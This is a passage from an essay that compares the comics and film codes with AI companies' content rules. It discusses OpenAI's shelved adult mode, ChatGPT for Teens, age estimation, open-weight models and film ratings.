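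Marvel's challenge was much more respectable. The federal health department asked Stan Lee for a story warning young readers about drugs, and he wrote one for three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man*, dated May to July 1971. Spider-Man saves a man on drugs who has walked off a roof believing he can fly, and later his friend Harry Osborn collapses after taking pills. Although the story condemned drug use, the Comics Code Authority (CCA) refused to approve it. Marvel's publisher, Martin Goodman, printed the issues without the CCA's seal, and they sold well.

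The publishers had already approved a looser code in January 1971, before the first of the three issues went on sale, though people often credit this story with the change. The new code allowed some sympathy for criminals, and it let stories show corrupt officials if they were punished. It also allowed vampires and werewolves in the "classic tradition" of *Dracula* and *Frankenstein*. Zombies lacked that literary pedigree and stayed banned, so Marvel called its zombies "zuvembies". The Spider-Man story did bring about a new rule on drugs. Within months the publishers agreed to allow stories about addiction that presented it as a vicious habit, and DC soon published one about a young hero addicted to heroin, with the code's seal.

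Specialist shops weakened the seal far more. In the early 1970s Phil Seuling, a Brooklyn teacher who ran comics conventions, arranged to buy comics directly from publishers at a better discount in exchange for giving up the right to return unsold copies. The shops that grew out of this system served older readers and did not require a seal. By the 1980s publishers could make money from comics that never reached a newsstand. DC dropped the seal from its horror series *Swamp Thing* in 1984 and published *Watchmen* without it in 1986.

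The publishers relaxed the code again in 1989, and by then the seal mattered mainly for children's comics and newsstand sales. Marvel left in 2001, after the CCA rejected an issue of *X-Force*, and set up its own ratings. DC and Archie, the last two publishers in the program, left in January 2011.

The comics code lasted about forty years after Marvel openly broke it, while the film code lasted fifteen after *The Moon Is Blue*. Once franker comics had their own shops, publishers could easily keep the code for their other titles. The film studios had no such division until they adopted ratings, so they had to argue over the same rules each time they wanted to release a frank film. The comics code's longer survival therefore doesn't mean it was the stronger of the two.

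### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI loosened its policy without any comparable breach. In a new Model Spec published in February 2025, it declared that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model does not cause significant harm. The biggest change for fiction concerned sexual content. In *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, Wilkins contrasts OpenAI's earlier stance against all such content with the new rule, which completely prohibited only content involving minors.

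In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT, under the principle "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

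Part of the problem was technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and its engineers struggled to reverse that reliably. When they trained on data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.

The age checks were not accurate enough either. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of requiring identification. The Next Web gives the error rate as about 10 per cent of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* gives a more specific figure, that the system took minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time, and puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week. If that rate held for all of them,

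minors treated as adults = 100 million × 0.12 = 12 million a week.

OpenAI could reduce that number by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but it would then misclassify more adults.

OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder. One adviser warned that the company might create a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees doubted that erotica had anything to do with OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" compared with the risk to the company's reputation.

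Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources in the *Financial Times*, and the outlets that repeated the story emphasise different causes. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* treats investor criticism and internal resistance as decisive. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) also mentions competition from Anthropic and Google, which led OpenAI to concentrate on its main products. The accounts are compatible, but they don't show whether accurate age checks would have saved the plan.

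The plan is still on hold. In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and that OpenAI had no launch date for adult mode but had not ruled it out. OpenAI does not appear to have set one since.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI went ahead with stricter rules for younger users on 18 August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens and began automatically enrolling every user under eighteen that it could detect. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot may not use romantic language with them or imply that it has feelings. It also has tighter limits on violence, self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit material, according to Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026). Parents who link their accounts can get alerts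 about some serious risks but can't read the conversations.

A ban on romantic language is sensible when the chatbot is speaking as itself. If the ban also covered characters in a story, a sixteen-year-old could not get help with a love scene as mild as those in many books assigned at school.

Critics made two different objections to the teen version. Elgan argued that OpenAI had shown it could switch off harmful features and had chosen to leave them on for adults. That argument works for a chatbot that pretends to love its users, since adults can also become attached to one. It is much weaker for violent or sexual fiction, which many adults want and which can be suitable for them.

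Others thought the protections did not work. The day after the launch, Tangermann (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, judged from early impressions that the new version was unlikely to help much. In October, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for children, published more extensive tests. It found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, wrote that safeguards OpenAI had promised were not working.

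These results make it harder for OpenAI to loosen its rules for adults. An adult mode is safe for children only if the company can identify them and then protect them, and the tests cast doubt on whether it protects them.

### Pressure to loosen

Competition loosened the film code because franker films sold tickets. Its effect on AI companies has been less consistent. After users had xAI's less restricted Grok edit photographs to undress people, some countries blocked it and xAI had to change it. TechSpot connects that scandal with the worries of OpenAI's investors, so Grok's looser rules may have made OpenAI more cautious rather than pushing it to loosen its own.

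AI companies also want different customers than the studios did. Television had taken the family audience, so a studio could gain by making films for adults. OpenAI wants to sell ChatGPT to businesses, and employers have little reason to value erotica in software for their staff and may be put off by it. This pressure should be weaker for murder and cruelty in fiction, which rarely embarrass anyone, and OpenAI did loosen its rules on crime in 2025.

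Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to the underground comics. Anyone can download one, run it without a company's filters and train it further on the kind of fiction they want. Hobbyists routinely publish altered versions that refuse very little. The largest models need expensive hardware, but smaller ones run on a good home computer, and some companies rent out access to altered models. A romance novelist whose request ChatGPT refuses can therefore use one of these models instead.

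But this outlet solves the problem of refusals better than that of softened stories. Two of the five models that spelled out morals and tidied up endings in *StoryScope* were open-weight, from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it to write a cunning villain. That would probably take further training on good fiction, or a base model never tuned as an assistant.

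Open-weight models also put less commercial pressure on the big AI companies than foreign films put on studios or comics shops put on publishers. Columbia bought an art-house distributor because it wanted the money frank films were making. If erotica has as little upside as OpenAI's investors believed, OpenAI can leave it to competitors.

Developers' settings may loosen the rules more quietly. OpenAI lets developers override most of its guidelines, so the maker of a horror game can ask for a harsher narrator without OpenAI changing what everyone else gets. As with the studios' subsidiaries, the franker work appears under another company's name. The limits on erotica and extreme gore still apply.

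### Pressure against loosening

Film studios and comics publishers feared boycotts and censorship laws, but parents rarely sued them over a story's effect on a child. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths by March 2026, according to The Next Web, and listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. Most of these lawsuits have little to do with fiction, but a company worried about being sued may limit dark fiction as well, because its lawyers can't predict which conversations a court will regard as fiction.

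Investors have also pushed towards caution. The bankers behind the film studios in the early 1930s wanted predictable films, but they had little reason to object to a sexy one that made money. OpenAI's investors had more reason to object to adult mode, because even a modest scandal could lower the value of the whole company by more than such a small product would earn.

Child-safety law is growing stricter, whereas film law was loosening by the 1950s. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. A general chatbot may fall below that threshold, but other states can write broader laws. In October 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots that requires some protections for minors and lets injured users sue. In June 2026, OpenAI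 made youth protection a priority in its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026).

Age-based laws do not have to make fiction tamer for adults. In 1968, the threat of local age-classification laws helped loosen the limits on films for adults, because studios could comply by keeping children out. AI companies could do the same if they could reliably tell which users were children.

### One standard for everyone, or one for each age

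Under the film code, a film for adults had to be acceptable for children too. OpenAI rejected that idea, at least in principle, when it loosened its policy in 2025. The Decoder quotes Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, as saying that no single model could have standards "that everyone in the world will love".

The ratings of 1968 solved this problem for filmmakers. G films were for everyone and M films were for mature audiences. People under sixteen could see an R film only with an adult, and could not see an X film at all. A director could now show an unpunished crime or a sexual relationship and still get an official rating. The X-rated *Midnight Cowboy*, about a male prostitute in New York, won the Academy Award for best picture in 1970. The ratings also gave parents some information about a film before their children saw it.

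Enforcement of the film ratings was poor. Respress sent questionnaires to 900 high-school students in thirty states and to 106 cinema owners, and concluded that the ratings were effective for about a quarter of teenagers. Teenagers had no trouble getting into restricted films, and only about 30 per cent of parents used the ratings to choose films for them. Respress also describes a 1970 study by Richard Randall, which found that New York cinema staff let underage customers in, though many teenagers followed the rules on their own. The surveys are old and the people who answered by post may not have been typical, but the results suggest that ratings helped adult films far more than they protected children.

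Ratings also left filmmakers with a commercial reason to censor themselves. The association had not trademarked the X, so pornographers used it to advertise their films, and many newspapers and cinemas then refused anything with an X. In 1990 the association replaced it with NC-17, but most cinemas would not show NC-17 films either. Studios began writing contracts that required directors to deliver films rated no stricter than R. Adults could legally have watched the original version of Stanley Kubrick's *Eyes Wide Shut* in 1999, but Warner Bros. did not think it could sell an NC-17 film, so for the American release it put digital figures in front of the couples in an orgy scene.

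OpenAI has so far built only the restrictive half of such a system, a stricter chatbot for teenagers, and adults are still waiting for a freer one. Its investors fear erotica much as the studios feared an X rating. If OpenAI launches an adult mode, a similar stigma could keep schools and employers from allowing it, and many people would probably stay with the default version to avoid an identity check. Writers of bleak but unerotic fiction would then depend on whether OpenAI allowed it in the default version.

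A film's rating applies to a finished work that anyone can watch and argue about. An AI company has to classify the user, because the story doesn't exist until the user asks for it. If its system mistakes a forty-year-old crime novelist for a fifteen-year-old, the novelist may get a milder murder scene and never learn why.
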